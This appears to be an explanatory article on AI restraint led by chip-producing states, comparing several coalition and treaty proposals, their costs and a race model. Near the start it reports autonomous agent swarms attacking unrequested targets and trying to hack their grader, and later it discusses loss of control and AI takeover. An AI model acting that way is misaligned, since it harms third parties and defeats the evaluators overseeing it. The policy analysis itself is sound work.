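# AI restraint led by a coalition of chip-producing states

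## The plan and the objection it answers

AI restraint led by a coalition of chip-producing states is a strategy for limiting dangerous artificial intelligence without waiting for every country to agree. The United States and the allied states that together control the production of advanced AI chips (the coalition) would place binding limits on their own AI development. They would then use their control of the chips to bring other countries under the same limits, or to hold back those countries' AI development. The strategy is mainly a reply to the objection that restraint is pointless because a rival will build dangerous autonomous AI anyway.

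Autonomous AI agents carry out long tasks with little human supervision. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of these agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. The damage was small, but Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over machines across the whole internet. Such harm would spread beyond the country whose company built the agents. So if one country holds back and another does not, everyone still faces the danger, and the cautious country also loses its lead.

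The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. There is also some evidence that China intends to keep developing AI. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "development is paramount", according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

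Even people who want a slowdown concede much of this. Amodei wrote on 6 December 2026 that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but thought it was worth trying. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he considers it more realistic that democracies will constrain China through export and security measures, while China slows its own work because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power.

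The objection rests on the assumption that the rival can build these systems whatever anyone else does. The chip strategy is meant to make that assumption false. Other replies don't challenge it. For instance, *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which a single AI company stops training, resuming if nobody follows. That limits what the company loses by going first, but leaves a determined rival just as able to continue.

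### The three moves

Coalition members first restrain their own developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The restraints can range from mandatory safety tests to a halt to the largest training runs. Control over chips helps enforce these domestic rules too. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that a company refusing oversight should lose the right to amass the chips it would need for the largest runs.

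Members also pool their control over AI chips and the tools that make them, because no member controls the whole supply chain. American firms design most of the chips, a Taiwanese firm makes them, and a Dutch firm builds machines essential to making them. A member that withheld its own part while its allies kept selling theirs might lose revenue and achieve little.

The coalition then offers chip access to outside states, on the condition that they adopt the same limits as its members. In Belfield's version, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. Under O'Keefe's proposal in *Chips for Peace* (2024), states that join would also share in the economic benefits of AI, and members that break the rules could be expelled, which would cut them off from frontier hardware and software.

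The moves depend on each other. The objection would apply to members that limited themselves but left chips on open sale. Withholding chips without such limits would simply be an attempt to win the race, and outsiders would have little reason to see the policy as anything else. China's commerce ministry already sees it that way. Amodei's essay called for a slowdown and also asked Washington to stop selling AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and the ministry took this as one more sign that Washington wants "technological hegemony", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The suspicion has some basis, since the United States and several allies already restrict chip exports, while Trump offered no specifics when asked in September about rules for the industry at home.

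### Compute, and why it takes so many chips

The three technical inputs to an AI model are data, algorithms and compute (the amount of calculation available to the developer). Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one basic arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. To set them, the developer trains the model on huge quantities of text, images or other data, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights a little so that the model does better. Training a large model on a lot of data takes an enormous number of FLOP. Belfield puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many.

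Developers pay for more compute because it improves their models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the "scaling laws" researchers have found, in which basic measures of a model's performance improve smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size increase together. The compute used to train the largest models has doubled roughly every six months since 2010.

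Ordinary processors are too slow for training at this scale. AI chips do the relevant arithmetic tens to thousands of times faster, according to If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* Even so, a leading training run in mid-2025 took more than 100,000 chips running for months. A single chip would need 25,000 years to do the work that 100,000 chips do in three months. At about $30,000 each, the mid-2025 price of Nvidia's widely used H100, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, excluding the building and electricity.

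AI developers are building larger and larger clusters of chips. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues cited the announcement of a 20,000-chip cluster as notable. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate in December that developers were gathering hundreds of thousands of chips and would soon gather millions. Belfield thinks a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is possible by 2030, which would take tens of millions of H100-class chips and five gigawatts of power.

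Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a finished model takes only perhaps a few dozen chips. Serving the public takes thousands, though, and most AI compute goes to running models rather than training them. An outsider short of chips can therefore deploy fewer copies of whatever model it has, and gets less use out of it. But if it somehow obtains a model that another country trained, it can still run some copies, because a chip embargo is unlikely to keep that little hardware from it.

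China is also weakest in chips. Chhabra told the Senate that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute, and meaningfully lagged only in compute. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in total computing power at about ten to one and growing.

### Why chips can be counted and withheld

It is very hard to keep software from people who want it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or data set easily and almost for free, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Criminal and intellectual property laws slow copying, but they work badly across borders.

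A chip is a physical object, so whoever holds it can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same processing time on it. When chips are rented, the cloud company that owns them decides whose programs run on them. Chips have serial numbers and published specifications, so a regulator who knows how many of each type a company owns can estimate how large a model it could train.

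Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. *If Anyone Builds It* considers a state that puts a data centre inside a mountain. The site would need power, and transmission lines are conspicuous. Diesel generators would avoid the lines, but they would burn about a tank truck of fuel a day to run 10,000 advanced chips, and about twenty trucks a day to run 200,000, for months. A nuclear plant would be at least as noticeable. But a few crates of chips crossing a border give off no such signs, so it is much easier to find a data centre than to intercept the chips on their way to it.

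A trained model's weights are stored as a file, so if a developer publishes them or a spy steals them, an outsider gets the model without owning the chips used to train it. Controlling hardware therefore achieves much less than it seems to unless the coalition also guards its models, which is why O'Keefe includes cybersecurity requirements alongside export controls.

### The comparison with enriched uranium

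Nuclear policy is the usual precedent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, tracking where they are and keeping them from dangerous hands. The comparison has a real basis, since a state that wants a bomb must get hold of uranium or plutonium and process it in large, costly plants. The international system controls those steps because it cannot control knowledge of physics. Sastry and colleagues compare the individual chip to a centrifuge, the data centre to an enrichment plant, and the trained model to the enriched product.

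Chips look easier to control than nuclear goods in some respects. Each of the sensitive goods that the main nuclear export group covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three. Chipmakers can also build controls into their products, which is impossible with uranium. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* lists chips that report their location, connect only to approved partners, or stop working when a licence runs out.

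O'Keefe favours the comparison but points out that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. This is probably the most important reason to distrust the comparison. Most governments give up very little by forgoing weapons-grade material, whereas a government without AI chips gives up medical research, business software and much else unrelated to catastrophe. The threat of exclusion is therefore stronger than its nuclear counterpart, but exclusion is also harder to justify and more likely to drive excluded states to make their own chips.

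Methods for inspecting how chips are used are also young. Nuclear inspectors can measure radiation and infer what a plant has been doing, but chips give off no such signal. An inspector at a data centre still needs the owner's cooperation, or some trustworthy device, to learn whether its machines are training a frontier model or forecasting the weather. Keep the Future Human takes the optimistic view that present chips already contain the hardware for a first version of such controls. O'Keefe is less sure that they would survive a well-resourced adversary, and that doubt ought to carry more weight here because the adversary may be a state. Nuclear inspection took decades to mature, and it often improved after crises had exposed its failures.

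Stolen or published model weights have no good nuclear equivalent either. Sastry and colleagues point out that a bomb design is of little use without the nuclear material, while model weights are most of what a user needs.

### Rival orders, and what this one depends on

Others would take the steps in a different order. Keep the Future Human would first have the two main rivals, the United States and China, each decide against building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and then conclude a verified agreement with each other and with other states. Anthropic's paper on the two countries' prospects in 2028 would first have democracies stay ahead in AI, helped by their advantage in compute, and then shape the rules from that position.

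The coalition plan avoids waiting for Beijing's consent, but it needs willing members and firm control of the chips, both of which are hard to secure. The United States is an indispensable member, and its president currently answers questions about slowing down by talking about winning. Amodei's request to Washington covered chip smuggling and remote access (the use of chips in another country's data centre over a network) because either can give an outsider computing power without a licensed import.

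The offer must also be good enough that an outside state prefers limited AI with the coalition's chips to unlimited AI with whatever chips it can make or smuggle. O'Keefe warns that an offer generous enough to attract states could also let one of them collect chips and model weights and then leave.

The plan also needs enough time for outsiders to feel the shortage and for members to use the delay well. China is trying to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on the coalition, and better hardware and algorithms keep reducing the cost of reaching any given level of capability. Sastry and colleagues conclude that control over compute may affect when and to whom a capability spreads more than whether it spreads.

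## The proposals and the order of their moves

Anyone who wants a coalition to limit AI by controlling chips has to decide what its members will give up, which states must join at the start, what outsiders will get for joining, and what will happen to those that refuse. The main proposals differ on all four questions, and most sharply on China's role. Some treat China as an outsider that the coalition must win over or hold back, while others hold that nothing useful can begin unless China is a founding partner.

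### Starting with allies

O'Keefe's Chips for Peace (July 2024) is named after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on promoting the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Member states would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits, and preventing non-members from undermining the first two commitments.

The regulation would cover only risks of global catastrophe, such as a model that helps terrorists engineer a pathogen, or autonomous agents that nobody can control. O'Keefe leaves the content of the safety standards open, because nobody yet knows how to solve all the safety problems, but suggests starting with tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment. The agreement would not apply to models without such capabilities, and each member could treat those as it liked. For models that had them, clear rules would determine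 whether and how the company could deploy them. O'Keefe expects technical safeguards and ordinary law enforcement to be enough in many cases. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing. O'Keefe sets no limit on the size of the models that members may train.

Benefit-sharing is meant to compensate states for the burdens of the other two commitments. The countries that stand to gain most from AI would fund programmes for those that would otherwise gain little. A poorer member might choose subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, or cash. O'Keefe wants poorer members to help write the terms from the beginning, since some feel that similar programmes at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) fell short of their promises.

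Members would coordinate export controls on chips to stop the spread of high-risk systems, and could extend the controls to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of dangerous models. O'Keefe compares the early version to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries during the Cold War. As the arrangement became more important, members might want formal procedures to keep the strongest of them from acting alone.

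A central organisation would set the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, and members would also review one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, already do. Powerful members would add their own intelligence work and diplomacy. A state that still failed to comply would risk being expelled and cut off.

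That penalty would deter a small chip importer much more than it would deter the United States, whose companies design most chips. O'Keefe concedes a related weakness. The plan works best if private companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government may not regulate in good faith if it is building such systems itself or protecting a national champion.

O'Keefe starts with the United States and its democratic allies because together they can shut others out of the chip supply. Membership would be open to most states willing to accept the whole package. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join, but warns that if China builds an independent chip industry, its absence would seriously weaken the agreement.

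Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would make the same exchange depend on certification by an International AI Agency. Its model is Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material and processing equipment only to states that comply with the IAEA's safeguards. The rule would apply only to large quantities of the most advanced AI chips.

The regulation Belfield proposes could become stricter than O'Keefe's. Companies would first notify the government of very large training runs, with 10²⁶ FLOP as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. Later they would submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually they might need a regulator's approval to start it. Regulators could also delay a model's release until independent tests showed it was acceptably safe. But the trade restrictions would be narrow. Belfield estimates that they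 would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, and fewer than one in 400,000 chips of any kind.

Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part at the start. Belfield thinks they would have selfish reasons to do so, because an unsafe system trained abroad could harm them, and a "compute haven" with lax rules could draw business away from them much as a tax haven does. A state that failed certification would get no large shipments of chips, but it could fix its rules and apply again.

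Belfield expects China to stay outside at first because of its general rivalry with the United States, its anger at the export controls and allied fears of espionage. Even so, the agreement would let China regain access by accepting verified limits, an option that the controls in force when Belfield wrote did not offer.

Belfield would begin with a registry of advanced chips, which could work with reports from as few as six companies. Members would then make the latest recorded holder of each chip responsible for it and carry out random audits. Next, they would require security features in the chips. In the last phase, they would withhold chips from states without certified regulation. Belfield reasons that governments will tighten their export controls anyway, and that good controls leave them free to decide later whether to use those controls for safety. The obvious danger is that they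 never take the last step, which would leave them with an excellent system for denying chips to a rival but no offer of chips in return for regulation.

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a more openly political version, a global coalition of democracies. Its members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their AI rules, help one another defend against AI-enabled attacks, and spread the economic gains, for example by aligning their approval of new medicines.

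Amodei compares the domestic rules to those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that oversees aircraft safety. A qualified outside tester would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block the model's release. This restraint falls far short of a halt because it applies only to deployment. A company could still train a model that failed the tests and use it internally, so the rules would do little to prevent loss of control.

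Amodei wrote that stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, but did not want governments to act before the evidence justified it. A few months later, Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

Amodei would start with democracies for military reasons as much as for safety. He expects AI to become the main source of national power, and thinks a country three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing a Second World War army. The coalition would begin with like-minded states, then admit others prepared to meet its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression, and ideally end up including everyone. China could therefore adopt every safety rule on the list and still not qualify unless its government also changed how it rules. To get Belfield's certificate, a state would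 only have to regulate AI properly, whereas Amodei's coalition would be partly a safety agreement and partly an alliance against authoritarian governments.

### Starting with China

The plans that demand much heavier restraint include China from the start. The most severe is the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. They think this may take decades.

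Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth around half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Members would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers evade the limit on compute. People could keep using existing models, and specialised systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

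The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and try to recruit every other country. States that joined could get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Members would first restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out. They could then impose economic sanctions and, if a state still worked towards superintelligence, disrupt the project by unspecified means. Scher and colleagues mention past interventions by countries to stop violations of arms-control agreements, so they evidently don't rule out force.

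They would start with both powers because they expect a joint pause to gain more time than an American one. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but everyone else continued, the next competitor would catch up within perhaps a couple of years. They admit that the treaty would give up America's lead and that no government is currently willing to sign it. To address that unwillingness, they propose a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building, which governments could begin before they were ready for a ban.

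AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a less drastic plan. It is a year-by-year scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends this scenario and calls it Plan A.

The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the project, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They order chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and both send inspectors to check. They then use sales records and other evidence to find existing chips, about 98.5% of them by the scenario's estimate. The chips go into data centres that each side can audit, so neither has to trust the other's promises.

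Development then continues under a shared ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts, and spend about ten years using those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the transition over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Members would also give up most of their secrecy. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish essentially everything about how they train their models, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

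The scenario's American president seeks a deal first because advisers insist that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage. China accepts partly because it fears the same technology and partly because it is losing and would be better off with an enforced tie. Other countries join later as observers with little voting power. They get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture rather than a necessity, arguing that no other country could do much with AI by itself. Licensed sellers would presumably be barred from selling chips to a country that refused.

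Expulsion makes little sense as a penalty when only two members matter, so Kokotajlo would instead make the agreement reversible. After some years of peace, both countries will have more computing power than they had at the start, so they could race much faster than before if the deal collapsed. He therefore wants the data centres built since the deal to be destroyed in that event, leaving each side roughly where it began. The scenario's writers estimate a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen.

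In both of these plans, China helps run the chip controls, so the threat of exclusion falls mainly on third countries. The plans largely avoid the hardest question facing an allied coalition, whether it could force Beijing to accept limits, because Beijing would already have agreed to them. But they depend on China's agreement, which the coalition was supposed to make unnecessary.

In Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre proposes that China and the United States each decide against superintelligence first and then conclude a treaty. Aguirre sees little precedent for outsiders stopping a great power from developing a technology it badly wants. There is more precedent for great powers choosing not to develop a technology. For instance, armies could probably produce cloned or genetically engineered soldiers but have not done so.

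In the example in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the United States acts before any treaty exists. Its government asks every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop new training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. It urges other governments to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they do not. Within about a year, it also requires companies to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and makes large chip clusters depend on regular permission from a remote controller.

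Next, the United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and set up an agency to enforce it. Signatories could receive technical support, while export controls would limit other countries' access to high-end hardware. Aguirre intends these controls to bring in the remaining countries once the main rivals agree, not to persuade China.

### Widening the lead first

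Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published a month before Amodei's essay on the coalition of democracies, recommends almost the reverse. According to the paper, American models are at least several months ahead of China's best. It proposes that the United States and its allies extend this lead to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. They would do this by tightening controls on chips and chip-making equipment, stopping Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and promoting American AI abroad. The paper proposes no new limits on members' own AI development.

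Anthropic gives several reasons for this order. It wants democracies to shape the rules, and it thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. Its argument most directly relevant to restraint is that if Chinese models are only just behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing the race.

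That argument is partly reasonable. A country with a two-year lead could give up six months to caution and still be ahead, which is impossible with a lead of three months. But having a long lead doesn't commit a country to slowing down. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, American companies are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is still growing. The paper describes the lead as breathing room for democracies to set rules, but includes no commitment to use any of it to slow down. A government that now refuses to give up a lead of several months might be just as attached to one of two years, particularly if it had come to see the lead as the basis of its security.

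Others doubt that rivals would let anyone get so far ahead. "Superintelligence Strategy", which would have governments track AI chips like enriched uranium, also proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. States would hold back because they feared one another, so none would have to volunteer first. Chip controls would serve mainly to keep the technology from terrorists and other rogue actors. This approach fits poorly with Anthropic's, because Anthropic wants a commanding American lead and the deterrent is meant to punish any attempt to get one.

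### Who would actually hold back first

| Proposal | What members give up | Who must join at the start | What joining brings | What refusal brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe, Chips for Peace | Freedom to deploy dangerous models outside common safety rules; part of the gains from AI | The United States and allied chip-producing states | Chips, models, and aid such as subsidised access or cash | Export controls on chips, and possibly on cloud computing and model weights |
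| Belfield, Secure Chips Agreement | Unsupervised frontier training and release | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | The right to import advanced chips in large quantities | No large imports until the state complies |
| Amodei, coalition of democracies | Freedom to release models that pose unacceptable risks | Like-minded democracies | Chips, chip-making equipment, economic cooperation and mutual defence | No chips or chip-making equipment for adversaries |
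| Keep the Future Human | Training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP | The United States for the pause; China and other chip-making states for the treaty | Technical support and access to high-end hardware | Export controls; the United States may also lift its own pause |
| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | The United States and China | Security benefits and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Export controls, then sanctions, then disruption of AI projects |
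| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Research secrecy, and capabilities above a shared ceiling | The United States and China | Data centres, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth | No licence to buy chips |
| Anthropic, lead first | No new limits | The United States and allies that already control chips | American AI products | Tighter controls aimed at China |

Only Aguirre proposes that a government stop some of its own companies' training before any other state agrees to do the same. This pause is mild at first. By Aguirre's account, the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP was higher than the compute used for any model that then existed, so it would have blocked future runs without shutting down current ones. The United States could also withdraw the pause if others failed to follow.

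O'Keefe, Belfield and Amodei would all let members regulate themselves without waiting for China, so in that sense they too put restraint first. But they ask only for testing and supervision, and in Belfield's case perhaps eventually for permission to train. Those who propose a ban or a hard ceiling want China's agreement before it starts. The proposals differ in this way because safety tests would reduce a country's lead only slightly, while a halt could eliminate it, and the more of its lead a country would lose under a measure, the less willing the measure's supporters are to have one side adopt it alone. None of the seven proposals has the coalition halt frontier training and maintain the halt until outsiders join.

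US policy is closest to Anthropic's order, since the United States restricts chip exports but has not adopted binding limits at home. Putting restraint first would now mainly mean adopting domestic limits to match its export controls.

Kokotajlo has moved toward a similar view. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, he said he perhaps regretted that nothing important happens in Plan A until the deal with China. Serious American regulation would probably make a deal more likely, because the United States could show a working version of what it was proposing. Such regulation might also be easier to achieve, since many Americans want AI regulated whatever China does. As an early step, Kokotajlo suggests that companies might have to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. That would slow the race without banning any particular model.

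According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo also argues that Chinese developers largely piggyback on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China as well. This can be true alongside the estimate by Scher and colleagues that an American pause would gain only six months. A Chinese company might need six months to reach the point where the Americans had stopped, and then advance much more slowly with no one ahead to copy.

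## What holding back first costs the coalition

How much the coalition loses by going first depends on how strict its restraint is. Safety rules, such as mandatory tests, take a small share of a developer's money and time. A slowdown lets progress continue at a reduced pace, while a halt stops the largest training runs.

Suppose the coalition is six months ahead, and an outsider keeps improving at the coalition's old pace. If the coalition halts, the outsider catches up in six months. If the coalition works at half its old pace, the outsider needs a year, and at 80% it needs two and a half years. All three times would be longer if the outsider needed a leader to copy to keep up its pace.

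### The price of safety rules

Scott Alexander estimated the cost of AI safety rules item by item in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, starting from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. Under rules like these, the biggest developers must publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results to the government and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

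The nonprofits METR and Apollo Research already run similar tests. Alexander guesses that METR spends about $5 million a year and Apollo about $15 million, and allows $25 million for a company like OpenAI to do the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to that. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the true figure to about 1%. He expects safety advocates to ask next for outside audits and chips that report their location, which might add another 1%.

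Alexander compares this 2% cost with America's roughly tenfold advantage in compute. If American developers could train a model ten times bigger than China's best without the rules, they could train one about 9.8 times bigger with them. He also equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, a 2% cost shortens that lead by three to six days.

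The estimate is weakest where it treats compliance as a separate expense. A reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, points to Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in the legal department. It argues that they slow the business by much more than 2.5% because everyone else has to coordinate with them. It also warns that safety rules tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008. The reply doesn't measure the slowdown at Facebook, so it gives no better number than Alexander's 1–2%, but it does make that figure look more like a minimum.

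Alexander considers a much worse case, with ten rules that each add 10% to the cost of training. Training would then cost twice as much, and the compute advantage would fall from tenfold to fivefold. By the same conversion, the United States would lose about four to seven months, which could be most of its lead. Anthropic puts that lead at several months or more, well short of what a tenfold compute advantage should give by Alexander's conversion.

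He answers that export policy matters far more. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that in 2026 America would add 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington also allowed direct sales of better chips to China. This is a good argument against people who oppose safety rules because of China and also want to sell China chips, but it doesn't reduce the burden that onerous rules would impose.

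Delay probably matters more than money. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Several weeks is much longer than three to six days. But a company can often keep using a model internally while its release is delayed, so such delays hurt sales more than research. Requiring approval before training, which Belfield thinks might eventually be necessary, would delay the research itself. If a regulator took three months to review a large training run, that could use up half of a six-month lead.

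Some rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. According to the reply to Alexander, the security rules probably wouldn't add much, since companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars and Chinese progress doesn't seem to depend on stealing them.

### The price of slowing down or stopping

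Nobody can put a similar figure on a slower pace yet, because the companies that want one have not defined it. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists several possible standards, including limits on what models can do and on how much computing power goes into developing new ones. The choice of standard affects which companies would lose money. A company that had to move chips from research to serving customers would develop models more slowly but might earn more, while one that could not release its best model would lose sales straight away.

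The financial stakes are large in either case. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Delay also harms people. Amodei writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow down, and expects that progress will seem fast anyway.

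Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a long halt would leave the world exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a ban that inspectors can enforce today may become unenforceable once a dangerous model needs only the hardware of a university laboratory. For these reasons, Alexander thinks a halt should last decades at most.

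### When a leader can afford caution

A coalition that wants to do more than run tests has to know how much of its lead it can safely give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.

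The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

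*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead (Δ) divided by enmity (*e*), and can be completely safe once Δ is at least *e*.

The lead matters here only relative to what a team gains by being reckless. Suppose dropping every precaution would save a team a year and the leader is six months ahead, so Δ is 0.5. If enmity is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, it can take every precaution and still win.

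The enmity in this calculation is the second team's, because that team decides whether to cut corners. The coalition's room for caution therefore depends partly on how much Beijing fears an American success. Chip controls increase the coalition's lead, but they may also increase that fear. If a policy doubled both, the coalition would have no more room for caution than before. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

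They also calculate that if the teams' capabilities are random, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the risk to 42%. Two teams at maximum enmity face a risk of only 50% if they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because teams that can see a close rival have more reason to cut corners. This is awkward for any plan that relies on inspections, although inspections would normally come with an agreement to limit the race, and the calculations assume no such agreement.

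These percentages are not forecasts, and several of the model's assumptions matter for the coalition. Each team's capability is fixed from the start, so no team can catch up or copy another. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) relaxes this assumption in a model of two states, where the one behind may overtake the leader as both learn. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a swarm of autonomous agents built by the second-best developer could do a lot of damage. Finally, they assume that the leader wants only enough of a lead to win and gives up the rest to improve safety. A government that wants the lead for its own sake would behave differently.

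### Building a lead in order to spend it

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has helped work out how a leader could use its lead without an international agreement. In the most favourable scenario, the US government secures a large lead over China and uses it to go slowly. In a less favourable one, a responsible company has a lead of only one to twelve months to work with.

Greenblatt and his co-author would usually have the company keep advancing its AI systems until they could automate most AI research, including safety research. The company would then stop increasing their general capabilities and spend most of its remaining lead making them trustworthy and good at safety work. Finally, it would hand over to them the job of developing their successors. The company should keep some of its lead for after the handover, because the AI systems would also need time to work carefully.

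The pause comes late because a month of safety research should achieve more when capable AI systems are doing much of it. But the company could lose control of those systems before it stops. Greenblatt and his co-author accept some of that risk in exchange for more time at the end, and would pause earlier if the lead were large or if the methods for controlling AI looked likely to fail. Even with the pause, they think the most likely outcome is arguably that AI systems with the wrong goals take over, because a few months is so little time.

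Being able to pause for safety research is a much better reason to want a lead than simply wanting to win. A coalition might prefer to save its pause for later, since six months would produce more safety research once better AI systems could help. But a plan to pause later is easy to abandon, because the coalition would have to stop just when its systems had become most valuable, with competitors close behind.

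Another problem under the race model is that a rival may react to the attempt to build a lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would respond if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other kind of national strength irrelevant.

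### Bargaining before and after restraint
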